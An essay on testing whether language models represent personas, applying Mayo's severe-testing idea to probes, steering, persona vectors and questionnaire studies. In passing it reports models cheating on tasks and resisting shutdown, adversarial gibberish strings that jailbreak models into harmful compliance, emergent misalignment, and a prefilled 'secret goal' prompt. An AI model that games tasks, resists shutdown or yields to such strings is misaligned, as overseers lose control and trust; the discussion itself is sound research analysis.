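# Designing severe tests for claims that language models represent personas or characters

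## Background: language models, personas and severe tests

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes the probability of each possible next word. AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. To explain how the assistants behave, many researchers propose that the model has learned from its training text to simulate many people and fictional characters, and that the helpful assistant is one of them. They usually call such a simulated character, with its traits, beliefs and goals, a persona.

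If the account is right, a developer can change an assistant's conduct by changing what sort of character the training data imply, and can reason about the result roughly as one reasons about a person. But almost any chatbot transcript seems to fit the account, because somebody can describe a character who would have written it. Such a fit is weak evidence, so the interesting evidence comes from tests that the account could have failed. Philosophers of science call a test severe when a claim passes it and would probably have failed it if the claim were false.

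### From text predictor to assistant

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a language model as a conditional probability distribution, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ). The w's are tokens (words, parts of words, punctuation marks), and the formula gives the probability of each possible next token given all the earlier ones. To generate text, including everything a chatbot writes, a program repeatedly draws one token from the distribution, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer text.

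In pretraining, the first phase of training, the developer runs the network over a very large collection of books, web pages, code and forum threads. The developer adjusts the network's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine what it computes, so that it predicts the next token better. The resulting base model has no speaker of its own and continues whatever text it is given, such as a recipe or a quarrel. But predicting the people in a text well requires some understanding of what they want. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a base model helping to write a story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David for a job reference. David secretly wants the same job, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. A model would have trouble writing this without keeping track of what each character knows and wants.

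A base model can already serve as a crude assistant. A developer formats the text as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", fills in the user's request, and has the model write the Assistant's reply. Marks and colleagues cite work from 2021 that did this by placing fourteen sample conversations, all with a helpful Assistant, before the real one. Developers now add a phase of post-training, in which they train the model on such dialogues and reinforce the replies they like. Fine-tuning means any further training of an existing model, often on a small data set. It includes post-training, and researchers also use it in small experiments to see how a particular kind of data affects the model's behaviour.

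Ordinary speech does not distinguish the model, which is the network, from the Assistant, which is the character whose lines the network predicts. (Here, as in Marks and colleagues, "AI assistant" means the whole deployed system.) The essay *You've never talked to a language model* (2023) explains that the model in effect predicts both sides of the conversation, and the software stops it from writing the human's side. On this account, the model is the author of a character, and the person one seems to be talking to is about as real as Hamlet. So "Claude is cautious" may be a statement about the character or the network, and evidence for one claim may not support the other.

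### Reading and changing a model's internal state

While it processes text, the network computes long lists of numbers, its activations, for every token at every layer. In a large model each list has thousands of entries. One can treat a list like that as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a direction is then an arrow in that space. Suppose a researcher records the activations h on sarcastic text, records them again on plain text, and subtracts one average from the other:

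v = mean(h on sarcastic text) − mean(h on plain text)

The vector v may be how the model encodes sarcasm. Researchers call a vector built this way for a character trait a persona vector.

A probe is a simple classifier, often just a weighted sum of the activations, that a researcher trains to detect some property, such as whether the current speaker is sarcastic. If the probe does well on new text, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers use steering. They replace the activations h with h + αv while the model writes, where α sets how strongly the vector v is added, and see how this affects the text.

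Unlike both of these methods, a sparse autoencoder doesn't need the researcher to choose the property beforehand. It is a second network that learns to rebuild each list of activations from a few items in a very large dictionary. Researchers label each item, called a feature, by looking at the texts on which it is active. Marks and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Templeton and others found features that were active on human text showing sycophancy, secrecy or sarcasm. When Templeton's group added one of these features to the activations during a chat, the Assistant began to show the corresponding trait.

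There may then be tens of thousands of replies to score. Most groups use a judge model, another language model that reads each reply and grades it against written instructions ("how sarcastic is this, from 0 to 100?"). The judge's errors carry over into the experiment's results. For example, a judge that mistakes garbled text for sarcasm will give high sarcasm scores to replies that steering has garbled.

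### How the persona idea developed

In September 2022, just before ChatGPT came out, the pseudonymous writer janus published an essay called *Simulators*. According to the commentary *Janus' Simulators*, earlier writers on AI safety had argued over whether future AIs should be agents that pursue a goal by themselves, genies that carry out orders, or oracles that answer questions. janus thought that language models such as GPT-3 were none of these. The essay compares a language model to the laws of physics, which govern people without sharing their goals. The model is a rule for continuing a text, which janus calls a simulator, and the characters in the text are its simulacra. These characters can have opposite aims in the same scene, and they disappear when the scene changes. "None of these simulacra are the algorithm itself," janus writes. From this janus concluded that a model whose objective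 is prediction can simulate agents with any goals, and as competent as the model's own power allows. The essay calls this the prediction orthogonality thesis.

That is mostly a view about how to describe a predictor. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) made two claims about what happens inside one. First, a model predicting the next word sometimes infers a partial representation of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced the text, or of people mentioned in it. Second, these representations then drive what the model writes. Andreas illustrated this with a toy experiment.

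Andreas generated 10,000 encyclopedia articles of ten propositions each and trained a small network on them. Each article had no byline and was written as if by a single author of one of three types. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe a different set, and O-type authors believe everything in both, including the contradictions. Of the new articles he sampled from the network, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author, and 36% could only have come from an O-type author. A linear probe on the network's state at the fifth token correctly classified the author's type for 98% of new articles. When Andreas started the network from the average state for A-type articles, it generated A-type text 89% of the time and O-type text otherwise.

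The probe's 98% is about as high as accuracy could go, assuming that the two sets of propositions are equally large and do not overlap, and that five tokens are five propositions. An O-type author who picks at random will then draw all five from the same set one time in sixteen, and will be indistinguishable from an A-type or B-type author. Since a third of authors are O-types, even a perfect reasoner would be wrong about one time in forty-eight, and would score just under 98%. The natural baseline for the 89% is the 31% of articles that were A-type when the network wrote without intervention.

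The toy world makes the claim easier to support, because authorship is the only hidden thing in it. Andreas also describes a case with real text, in which Radford and others trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews, without the star ratings. A single unit tracked whether a review was favourable, and predicted the ratings of film reviews with 92% accuracy. Fixing that unit at a high or low value made the network write favourable or unfavourable reviews. Later persona research relies on the same pairing of a reading with an intervention. But this study found a representation of only one attitude, which is much less than a character.

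Shanahan and colleagues proposed in 2023 that people describe chatbots as playing roles, mainly to counter anthropomorphism. They add that the model maintains a distribution of characters consistent with the conversation so far, which each new line narrows, rather than settling on one role and then acting it. They support this with the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, questions it, gives up and asks for the answer. If the user then regenerates that last reply, the chatbot sometimes names a different object that also fits all the earlier answers. This could not happen if the chatbot had chosen an object at the start and stuck to it. (As they note, a chatbot with a hidden scratchpad could write its choice down.) The argument is good because the view they reject leads to a definite prediction, which fails. But they do not commit to a view on whether characters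 are explicitly represented inside the model, writing that "there is no need to take a stance on this here."

In *the void*, nostalgebraist (2025) argued that developers had asked models to play a character, the Assistant, who barely existed. When the first chat assistants appeared, the training text held no record of such a character, and the developers' own description of it was thin. The model had to fill in the rest, partly from whatever people had written about language models. In the discussion that followed, one reader noted that models sometimes cheat on tasks or resist being shut down, while the Assistant, if asked, says that it would not resist. So whatever character the training has instilled may not be the one that the developers wrote.

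Marks and colleagues gave the idea its current name, the persona selection model (PSM), in February 2026. According to PSM, pretraining teaches a model many personas, and post-training elicits and refines one of them, the Assistant. They "claim no originality for the ideas presented here" and cite Andreas, janus, Shanahan and nostalgebraist, among others. *LLMs roleplay characters*, an introduction for general readers, recommends starting with *Simulators*, *the void* and the PSM essay.

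Shanahan and colleagues offered a vocabulary, which can be more or less useful but is hard to refute. The PSM essay adds a claim that could be false, that the Assistant's traits largely determine what an AI assistant does, and collects evidence for it, including findings about the model's internal representations. Marks and colleagues leave open the large question of whether all of an AI assistant's goal-directed behaviour comes from the Assistant or some of it comes from elsewhere in the system.

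### Severe tests, from Popper to Mayo

Karl Popper, the philosopher who made falsifiability famous, held that an observation supports a theory only if it was a severe test of the theory, one in which the theory survived serious criticism. He did not work out what severity amounts to. He also refused to say that a theory with a good record was one to rely on: the record told you about the past, and the theory "may be true". The philosopher Deborah Mayo has spent several decades making the idea more exact. Mayo and Spanos (2006), in *Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction*, tie it to error probabilities, the rates at which a testing procedure would lead one astray. On their definition a claim H passes a severe test T with data x₀ when two conditions hold:

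1. The data x₀ agree with H.
2. Had H been false, T would very probably have given a result less favourable to H than x₀.

People usually check the first condition and forget the second. One can write the second as a number:

severity = P(a result less favourable to H than x₀, if H is false) = 1 − P(a result at least as favourable as x₀, if H is false)

The right-hand form is useful because it poses a practical question: how often would the test give a result this good if the claim were false? Severity depends on the test, the result and the claim together, so calling an experiment severe only makes sense if we say for which claim.

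Mayo and Spanos illustrate this with a student who gets a very high mark on a hard exam. Students who haven't mastered the material hardly ever get such marks, so hers is good evidence that she has mastered it. Now suppose the questions had leaked the night before. Her mark would still be consistent with mastery, but it would no longer be evidence of it, because students who know little would have done just as well.

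Mayo, in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018), calls the extreme case "bad evidence, no test". Here the data agree with a claim, but the method was practically guaranteed to find agreement and had little or no capacity to reveal flaws that were there. Her example is a cancer study at Duke University, where two researchers built a model to predict which chemotherapy would work for which patient. Over 100 patients joined trials based on it. Researchers can check such a model by holding back some of the data and seeing whether the model predicts them. The developers had dropped the samples that fitted badly, more than half of the total, so the check could hardly fail. When Baggerly and Coombes, at another centre, kept the held-back data intact, the predictions were no better than chance.

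Asking a chatbot what kind of character it is provides almost no test of whether its network represents that character. If it says it is curious and careful about the truth, this agrees with the claim that the network contains a representation of a curious and careful character. But post-training rewards replies in the voice of a helpful assistant, so the chatbot would very likely give the same description if the network held no such representation and had only learned which answers to such questions are rewarded.

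### A small example with steering

Suppose a researcher claims that a direction v in a model's activations represents a sarcastic character. The model answers a set of questions, and a judge model gives the answers an average sarcasm score of 10 out of 100. When the researcher adds v to the activations, the average rises to 40. The claim predicts an increase, so the data agree with it.

A rival explanation is that activations are easily disrupted, so a change of that size in any direction makes the replies curt and slightly odd, which the judge grades as sarcasm. If so, v is no different from an arbitrary direction, and the chance that it would raise the score by 30 points or more is the share of arbitrary directions that do so. The researcher can estimate this share by drawing 200 random directions, giving each the same length as v, and repeating the experiment with the same questions and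 judge.

| Random directions that raise the score by 30 points or more | Chance of so good a result under the rival account | Severity against the rival account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 120 of 200 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 4 of 200 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

The result for v is the same in both rows, so readers of a paper that reported only the rise from 10 to 40 could not tell which row applied. The size of the rise matters too. Suppose 60% of random directions raise the score a little and only 2% raise it by 30 points. The researcher then has good evidence if she saw a 30-point rise, but poor evidence if she saw a 3-point rise.

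The severity for the claim as a whole is at most 0.40, because the claim can be false in ways that random arrows do not test. For example, v might represent rudeness or short sentences rather than a sarcastic character. If a rudeness direction would have raised the score this much nine times in ten, the severity against that possibility is 0.1, whatever the random arrows did. The 0.98 in the second row is also the severity against only one rival, so it too is only an upper limit for the whole claim. Mayo makes the general point with swans in *Severe Testing* (2025). One white swan refutes "all swans are black", so it favours "90% of swans are white" over that claim as strongly as any evidence could. But it barely tests the 90% figure, because every other percentage above zero is still possible.

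Mayo and Spanos say that severity measures how well a claim has been probed, not how probable the claim is. A severity of 0.98 therefore doesn't mean that the claim is 98% likely to be true. Suppose that only 1 in 100 of the directions that research groups propose represents a character, that those directions always pass the test, and that the test has a 98% chance of rejecting each of the others. Of 10,000 proposed directions, the 100 that represent a character pass, and so do 198 (2%) of the other 9,900. Only about a third of the directions that pass represent a character.

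A claim can also be probable without being well tested. Physicists thought the Higgs particle probable, if not certain, long before 2012, but on Mayo's account it was not well tested until about then. Many people would likewise expect a network trained on thousands of novels to have learned something about characters, and they may well be right. But they would have expected this before anyone ran a steering experiment, and a result from the first row of the table adds very little support for it.

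## What persona claims say and what would count against them

Marks and colleagues state the persona selection model (PSM) in four parts. First, pretraining gives the network a probability distribution over personas, including several guesses about what the Assistant is like (helpful, rude, manipulative). Second, post-training acts as evidence about the Assistant, so training on an input x and a reply y shifts probability towards guesses on which the Assistant would answer x with y. Third, the result is still a distribution, so the version of the Assistant a user meets depends partly on chance and the earlier conversation. Fourth, the Assistant's behaviour is "a key determiner" of what the AI assistant does, so to predict the system one should ask what the Assistant would do.

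The second part is Bayes' rule applied to characters:

P(persona | x, y) ∝ P(y | x, persona) × P(persona)

Under PSM, good behaviour in training does not rule out a bad character who would have behaved the same way. In an invented example, the network initially assigns probabilities of 60% to a helpful Assistant, 30% to a rude one and 10% to a manipulative one. The developer then trains it on a patient reply to an insulting message. A helpful Assistant would have replied that way 50% of the time, a rude one 2% and a manipulative one 40%. After training, the probabilities are roughly 87%, 2% and 12%. The rude Assistant is now very unlikely, but the manipulative one is slightly more likely than before, because it too would often have replied patiently.

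Nobody can measure the starting percentages in a real network, and Marks and colleagues write only that post-training "can be viewed as" an update of this kind. The formula is therefore a better guide to the direction of a change than to its size.

### What PSM leaves open

Marks and colleagues also list five claims that are not part of PSM. The first is that the Assistant accounts for everything an AI assistant does. The second is that post-training teaches no new skills. No character in the pretraining text knew Anthropic's syntax for calling software tools, and under PSM the network learns that the Assistant knows it. The third is that there is a single consistent Assistant. If a user fills a prompt with examples of an assistant obeying harmful requests, the model often starts to obey too, and under PSM this is a response to overwhelming evidence about this particular Assistant. The fourth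 is that the model always stays in character, since it may instead continue text as a base model would. The fifth is that the model always portrays the character well.

Each of these is reasonable, but together they can account for most surprising transcripts. An odd reply might come from a less likely version of the Assistant, a lapse out of character or a poor portrayal, so no single transcript can refute PSM. Words like "largely" and "key determiner" also don't specify the minimum that the Assistant has to explain.

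Marks and colleagues say that behaviour "extremely different" from that of any human, fictional character or other persona would count against their claims, though they add that such cases are often hard to judge. They also point out that the network could have learned the Assistant from scratch, with internal states unrelated to those for other characters. That would contradict their account more clearly, but only on where the Assistant came from.

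### Six claims and their rivals

The persona hypothesis is easier to test when split into separate claims. The weakest, prediction, concerns only behaviour and could be true of a system with nothing inside it that resembles a character. The strongest, completeness, covers all goal-directed behaviour, so one clear exception would refute it. PSM makes some version of the first five claims below and leaves completeness open.

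| Claim | Content | Most credible rival account | A result that would count against the claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction | A description of the Assistant as a character predicts what the model does in new situations | The model repeats whatever training rewarded on similar prompts | Forecasters with the description do no better on new situations than forecasters with only a sample of past replies |
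| Decodability | Activations carry information about a character | They carry information about wording, from which anyone could guess the character | Where wording and character come apart, the probe follows the wording |
| Causation | That information drives what the model writes | Interventions disturb the network or change only its style | Removing the information, with the rest intact, leaves the character's behaviour as it was |
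| Bundling | Traits change together because they belong to one represented character | They change together because one general quality, such as harmfulness, affects them all | Training on one bad trait brings out other bad traits equally, whether or not they suit the character |
| Inheritance | Post-training builds the Assistant from characters learned in pretraining | Post-training builds it anew from general parts, such as word meanings | Large changes to the characters in the pretraining text make no difference to the finished Assistant |
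| Completeness | The Assistant's traits account for all goal-directed behaviour | Some of it comes from the network itself, or from a mechanism that chooses between personas | The model pursues one goal through many characters, none of whom has that goal |

A fair test of prediction needs a case where the character should make a difference and one where it should not. In *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026), the model receives a persona with a high or low taste for risk and makes two choices. One is between two sales regions with the same expected volume, and the other is between two phone cases that differ only in colour. Taste for risk should affect the choice of region but not the choice of colour. A model that ignored the persona would also keep choosing the same colour, so a stable colour choice means little unless the choice of region changes with the persona.

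If the colour does change, a believer in bundling can reply that bold people like bold colours, which may be true. In one version of the design, the prompt therefore states that the character is neutral about colour, so a shift would be out of character. Without some such control, almost any pattern of traits can pass for a personality. The best-known evidence for bundling is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on insecure code makes it broadly harmful. Readers of the PSM essay dispute whether PSM would have predicted this beforehand.

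There is some quantitative evidence for the rival account of decodability. Sofroniew and others (2026) found directions for emotion concepts in the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that work across many contexts. To show that these directions concern emotions and not just emotion words, they used stories whose writer was told to avoid the emotion's name and its synonyms. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) repeats the procedure with static word vectors, in which each word has one fixed list of numbers whatever its context. Averaging the vectors of a story's words identified the right emotion out of twelve for 41–51% of stories on new topics, compared with 8.3% for uniform guessing. The original stories are not public, so this tests the procedure and not Claude on the same texts. Still, if averaged word vectors can pass this test, passing it is weak evidence that a probe has found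 an emotion concept. The result does not bear on the steering experiments, because static word vectors produce no behaviour to steer.

Evidence for inheritance is easy to find and often weak. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that probes detect emotion equally well in base models and in models trained to follow instructions, and treats this as direct support for PSM. But an Assistant built from scratch would also need to track the emotions in users' messages, and we would not expect post-training to remove the base model's ability to do so. The probes would probably have given the same result if inheritance were false.

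*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports a riskier test. It extracts persona vectors from early pretraining checkpoints and adds them to the finished assistant, whose behaviour still changes. The test could have failed, since post-training could have overwritten those directions. The paper's conclusion that "Pretraining sets the persona" goes too far, because an Assistant newly assembled in post-training could also use trait directions inherited from pretraining.

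Changing the pretraining text is more direct. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) adds material about the desired persona from the start of pretraining. At the end of pretraining, the resulting model scored 52.1% on a test of the intended values, compared with 49.3% for an ordinary model, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.23). Averaged over pretraining, it did 3.9 points better on a test of misaligned answers. Most of the gap between the models appeared only after post-training. The paper's explanation is that pretraining instils the values and post-training turns them into behaviour. That may be right, but the extra text may simply have made it easier for the model to learn from post-training. A third model, pretrained on the same principles with no character attached, would help distinguish these explanations.

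Marks and colleagues caution that representations inherited from pretraining may be easier for researchers to interpret than new ones. If so, researchers will mostly find inherited ones, however many new ones there are.

### What it takes to represent a character

Machine-learning researchers often call any internal state of a network a representation. In that sense, the claim that models represent personas is trivial. Philosophers of cognitive science have stricter requirements, which Harding (2023) turns into three testable criteria in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*. The activations must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property.

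A probe can establish the first. Its success on unseen examples puts a lower limit on the mutual information between the property Z and the activations h:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

Here H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property, and H(Z | h) is what remains of it once one knows the activations.

To check whether the network uses the information about Z, the experimenter removes it, leaves everything else unchanged, and sees whether performance gets worse. Harding describes two obstacles. First, the network may decode the information differently from the experimenter's probe, so the intervention has to prevent every plausible probe from decoding it. Second, the same activations carry many properties, so removing one may damage another. The second obstacle is serious for personas, because a direction for cruelty may also carry rudeness or the fact that the text is fiction.

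In Harding's example of misrepresentation, the language model BERT wrongly rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room", and a researcher suggests that it took "waltzes" for a verb. This explanation makes sense only if an internal state can be wrong about a word. A persona version of the example might use a story in which a sincere woman sounds sarcastic. If the model represents her character, it may at first represent her as sarcastic and write her next lines accordingly. When the story reveals that she meant every word, that representation should change, whereas a mere record of sarcastic wording should not, because the wording is still the same.

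Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, would drop the third criterion. Someone who reads a map of Toronto upside down will reliably get lost, but it is still a map of Toronto. And a map with every side street wrong is perfectly good for a driver who stays on the highways. So accurate representation and success can come apart. Yetman asks instead that the state help to produce robust behaviour related to the feature, and that it do so over a range of tasks. (The same map carries information about the ink at the printing works, but it does not represent the ink to a driver, who does nothing with that information.)

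The range of tasks matters a great deal for personas. A state that affects answers to a personality questionnaire, but not how the model writes code or gives advice, could meet Harding's criteria for the questionnaire and still be a poor candidate for a character. Misrepresentation seems worth testing whether or not it belongs in the definition, because it helps to distinguish a character from the words that suggest one.

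### Why a trait direction is less than a character

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) builds persona vectors for 240 traits such as "dramatic" and "acerbic". For each trait, a model writes 2,400 replies when told to show it and 2,400 when told to suppress it. The researchers drop traits for which a judge model's scores differ too little between the two sets. Each vector is a single direction along which a text can be, for example, more or less acerbic. The vector also reflects anything else that differs between the two sets, such as reply length.

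Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, use "persona" for a stable profile that one can identify again on another occasion and interpret as a character with broadly coherent beliefs, values and traits. They separate three hypotheses. The first is that single directions shift behaviour in nearly all contexts. The second is that several directions together make up a space of possible profiles. The third is that certain regions of that space are stable and correspond to coherent profiles. Only those regions would be personas. Beckmann and Butlin also allow that a model can play many characters without adopting a stable profile for them.

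In the earlier example of David's lukewarm reference for Linda, an active direction for deceit shows at most that the passage involves deceit. To represent David, the network needs something that links the deceit to him and not to Linda, persists through ten pages about something else, and affects what he does when Linda finds out.

Emotions raise the same difficulty. According to *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 tracks the present speaker's emotion separately from the other speaker's. This attaches a state to a speaker, but the state is only the emotion operative at that point in the conversation, and someone can be briefly angry without being prone to anger.

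Beckmann and Butlin describe work by Gilg and others on a direction in a model's activations that tracks how much the model favours a task. In the default Assistant, it is strongly active for creative writing and weakly active for writing a phishing email, but it becomes strongly active for phishing when the model takes on an evil persona. A fixed link between the direction and certain topics cannot explain this change. However, the direction might track only how willing the next few sentences will sound, with no lasting record of who is speaking.

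Claims that a model represents a character's beliefs need still more evidence. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) sets four standards: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects, and use. For characters, accuracy has to mean accuracy about what the character believes. A network that represents a flat-earther well should represent the earth as flat whenever he speaks, along with the other things he would have to believe to maintain that view.

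### When the model plays the Assistant badly

AI assistants sometimes behave unlike any person or fictional character. Marks and colleagues discuss several such cases as "complicating evidence" and suggest that the network is simulating the Assistant badly.

Marks and colleagues use the example of a story in which a character states that water boils at 50°C. The author may know that this is false and want the character to be wrong. Or the author may be unable to do better, perhaps because he believes it himself. Or the line may serve some purpose other than portraying the character, such as hiding a coded message in the book's numbers. Marks and colleagues hold that only the third possibility would count against PSM. They think one of the first two is more likely when an assistant states that 9.11 is greater than 9.9 or miscounts the R's in "strawberry".

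Errors that served a purpose foreign to the Assistant, such as wrong digits that spelled out a message, would still count against PSM. So would skilled behaviour that suited no persona, because it could not be attributed to poor execution. But a wrong answer alone does not count against PSM, because it fits whether or not the network has the right answer available: either the author knew better and the character is mistaken, or the author was ignorant.

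*R²A* (2026), a paper on getting models to follow personas, has a formula that makes the difficulty plain:

π(τ | x, p) = ∫ q(z | x, p) P(τ | x, z) dz

A language model is given a task x and a persona description p. It enters persona state z with probability q, then behaves in way τ with probability P. "Right character, badly executed" means that q favours the right persona state, but P gives too little probability to the behaviour that fits it. But an observer sees only the overall behaviour π, and many combinations of q and P produce the same π.

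Suppose a language model gets 30% of sums wrong. It may be playing a careless Assistant who gets every sum wrong in 30% of conversations, or it may always be playing a careful Assistant and getting 30% of the sums wrong by mistake. These explanations can't be told apart if each conversation contains one sum. If each contains two, the model would get both wrong in 30% of conversations under the first explanation, and in 9% under the second if the mistakes are independent. Bad execution of a character becomes a testable explanation once it has a consequence beyond the error it was introduced to explain. If the odd behaviour is the only evidence of bad execution, any behaviour would pass the test, so the test has zero severity.

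A researcher can check the decimal mistake in a similar way, by putting the comparison of 9.11 with 9.9 into a textbook or giving it to a fictional accountant. If the network fails then too, the Assistant probably fails because the network lacks the ability. If only the Assistant fails, lack of ability is a poor explanation, and a defender of PSM has to explain why this character in particular would get it wrong. The researcher could then have the model write a story about an AI assistant facing the same question, and see whether the fictional assistant makes the same mistake.

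Claude Haiku 4.5's error about 3 + 5 = 8 is harder to explain by a lack of ability. Asked whether the equation is true, the model concluded in its reasoning that it was, but began its answer by calling it incorrect, then corrected itself and apologised. Marks and colleagues attribute this to a strong bias towards answering "No" to simple yes/no questions about arithmetic. They guess that the network models the Assistant both as someone who says "No" to such questions, perhaps suspecting a trick, and as someone knowledgeable. They compare this to an actor being given inconsistent stage directions.

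The obvious rival explanation is that the form of the question triggers a verbal habit, whoever is answering. If suspicion of tricks causes the "No", it should become rarer when a small child asks for help with homework, or when the model answers as a trusting pupil. A verbal habit would persist in both cases. Until someone runs such a test, the stage directions only redescribe the contradiction.

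In the last case, Zou and others (2023) used an automatic search to find strings of apparent gibberish that make models comply with harmful requests. Marks and colleagues doubt that such a string works as evidence of a more obliging Assistant. They accept that the cause lies outside the persona and say the string exploits a bug in the network, much as getting an author drunk might change a character. But they still explain the rest of the reply by the Assistant's character. The search favours strings that make the reply open with something like "Sure, here's instructions", and the most likely continuation of that opening is one in which the Assistant complies.

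Two experiments could count against that part of the explanation. If a researcher supplies the compliant opening without the string, the model should comply about as often as it does with the string. If she keeps the string but forces the reply to open with a refusal, the model should go on refusing. The appeal to a bug is much harder to test because it doesn't predict which strings will work. Researchers could at least check whether readings of the Assistant's traits change before the reply begins. If they do, and the change drives the compliance, then the string works through the persona. That result would support PSM, though it would mean Marks and colleagues were wrong about the bug.

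## Behaviour and questionnaires

The evidence about personas that is easiest to collect is what models write, because it requires no retraining and no access to their activations. It is relevant mainly to the prediction claim.

### Human-like remarks

When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that "our ancestors" evolved to seek it out, and referred to "our bodies" and "our biology". Marks and colleagues count this as evidence for PSM. They say the network draws on personas learned in pretraining, many of them human, and sometimes portrays the Assistant as a literal human. They also mention that OpenAI's o3 has claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro.

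Anthropic put a Claude model in charge of a small office shop, and the model told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, "wearing a navy blue blazer with a red tie". Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) calls this a "strange identity crisis". According to The Decoder, the model had recently claimed to have signed contracts in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the fictional home of the Simpsons.

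Marks and colleagues also report that Claude models express distress when users keep asking for harmful content, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro has expressed panic while playing Pokémon. They know of nothing in Claude's post-training that would directly reward such language. When they wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's reasoning as "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of", the model continued with "making paperclips", a stock example of a disastrous AI goal.

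On the rival account, the model has learned which phrases go together and represents no speaker. Such a model would also pass these tests. People wrote nearly all the explanations of human evolution in the training text, and they write "our ancestors". If nine in ten of those explanations use "our", the phrase-copying model passes nine times in ten, and the test's severity against the rival account is 0.1. Similarly, people arranging to meet a stranger often say what they will be wearing, and 742 Evergreen Terrace must be among the most familiar made-up addresses in English.

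The paperclip goal is slightly better evidence. Marks and colleagues argue that nothing in Claude's post-training would have encouraged this particular goal, which is a good argument that post-training didn't instill it. But this doesn't rule out the phrase-copying model, since "paperclips" is a likely word to follow an AI's "secret goal of". The model went on to reason about keeping paperclips out of its answer, then gave an ordinary answer that it would also have given with no secret goal.

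PSM also explains these cases in opposite ways. On its account, the network writes "our ancestors" because it portrays the Assistant as human, and "paperclips" because it portrays the Assistant as an AI. If PSM can fit either kind of slip, neither tests it much. A better test would keep the topic and change the speaker. If a Martian biologist explains the human taste for sugar, a model that keeps track of the speaker should write "their ancestors", while a model that copies phrases should often still write "our".

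*Gemma Needs Help* (Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders, 2026) is a more controlled study of distress. It scored how much frustration models express over several turns of conversation. By the eighth turn, over 70% of runs with Google's Gemma-27B had reached the paper's threshold for high frustration, compared with under 1% for every non-Google model tested. The base models of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo were about equally prone to distress, but post-training increased it in Gemma and reduced it in the other two.

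So distress is not simply what any network predicts of a human in the Assistant's position. Google's post-training may have selected a more anxious Assistant, as a defender of PSM could argue, but PSM did not predict which company's Assistant would be the anxious one. A developer who rewarded calm wording directly would also get a calm model.

### Personality questionnaires

A questionnaire at least gives a score that researchers can measure again. *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, 2026) describes a large-scale effort to do this, using a framework called PERSIST. The researchers gave 25 open models two tests designed for people. One has 44 statements on the Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), and the other has 27 on narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism. The models rated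 each statement from 1 to 5. The researchers shuffled the statements into 250 orders, reworded each one in 100 ways, and collected over 2 million responses. In most experiments they turned off randomness in choosing the next token, so any variation came from the order or the wording.

Larger models gave steadier answers, but even with over 400 billion parameters, models' answers to the same question had a standard deviation above 0.3. Letting models reason before answering generally made their answers less consistent. Rewriting the items to suit a language model ("Is depressed, blue" became "Focuses on negative aspects") did not help.

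Tosato and colleagues conclude that current models may lack the "architectural foundations" for consistent behaviour, which seems to me a stronger claim than the 0.3 supports.

A model that answers 4 in nine out of ten question orders and 5 in the tenth has a standard deviation of 0.3. The human figures in the study are population norms, so they measure how much people differ from one another, not how much one person's answers would change over 250 sittings. Shuffling the questions matters only when the model can see its earlier answers. PSM allows for some variation of this kind.

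A perfectly stable score would not have been strong evidence for a character either, because a model that had memorised one approved answer to each question would also produce one. The prediction claim depends on whether the answers predict anything else.

Questionnaire answers mostly don't predict how language models behave. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models questionnaires and then four tasks, which measured risk-taking, sycophancy, honesty about confidence, and implicit bias. Big Five scores predicted almost nothing about behaviour on the first three (correlations of at most 0.07). Questions about the task itself, such as how carefully the model intends to turn over cards in the risk-taking game, predicted behaviour much better. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the correlation was 0.67 for honesty,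 0.47 for sycophancy and 0.22 for risk-taking.

But a model that can see its own answers may simply act in line with them. In separate conversations, the correlation was still 0.53 for honesty but fell to −0.07 for sycophancy, so the sycophancy result from the shared conversation may only show that models matched their earlier answers. Only two of the 11 models kept a clearly positive correlation overall.

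There is a loophole in this design. Each correlation compares a model with itself under 54 settings, and if the Assistant's character were the same in all of them, there would be little to correlate. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) compares 25 models with one another instead, using scenarios built from the questionnaire statements. Models that rated themselves higher on a trait often did not rank higher on it in the scenarios. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) likewise found that stable self-reported traits do not consistently predict behaviour in tasks. (Tosato and colleagues do cite evidence that fine-tuned models can describe some of the habits they have learned.)

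These results count against using a questionnaire to describe the Assistant. They are weaker evidence against the prediction claim, because a description drawn from the Assistant's past conduct might still predict its behaviour well. People also describe themselves poorly, and we don't conclude that they have no character.

### Prompted personas and the default Assistant

Most controlled studies test a persona that the experimenter describes in the prompt, rather than the default Assistant, which needs no such description. A model might play Lord Voldemort badly because it represents characters poorly, or because its Assistant is so firmly established that a short prompt cannot displace it. The second explanation would suggest that the Assistant's behaviour is easier to predict.

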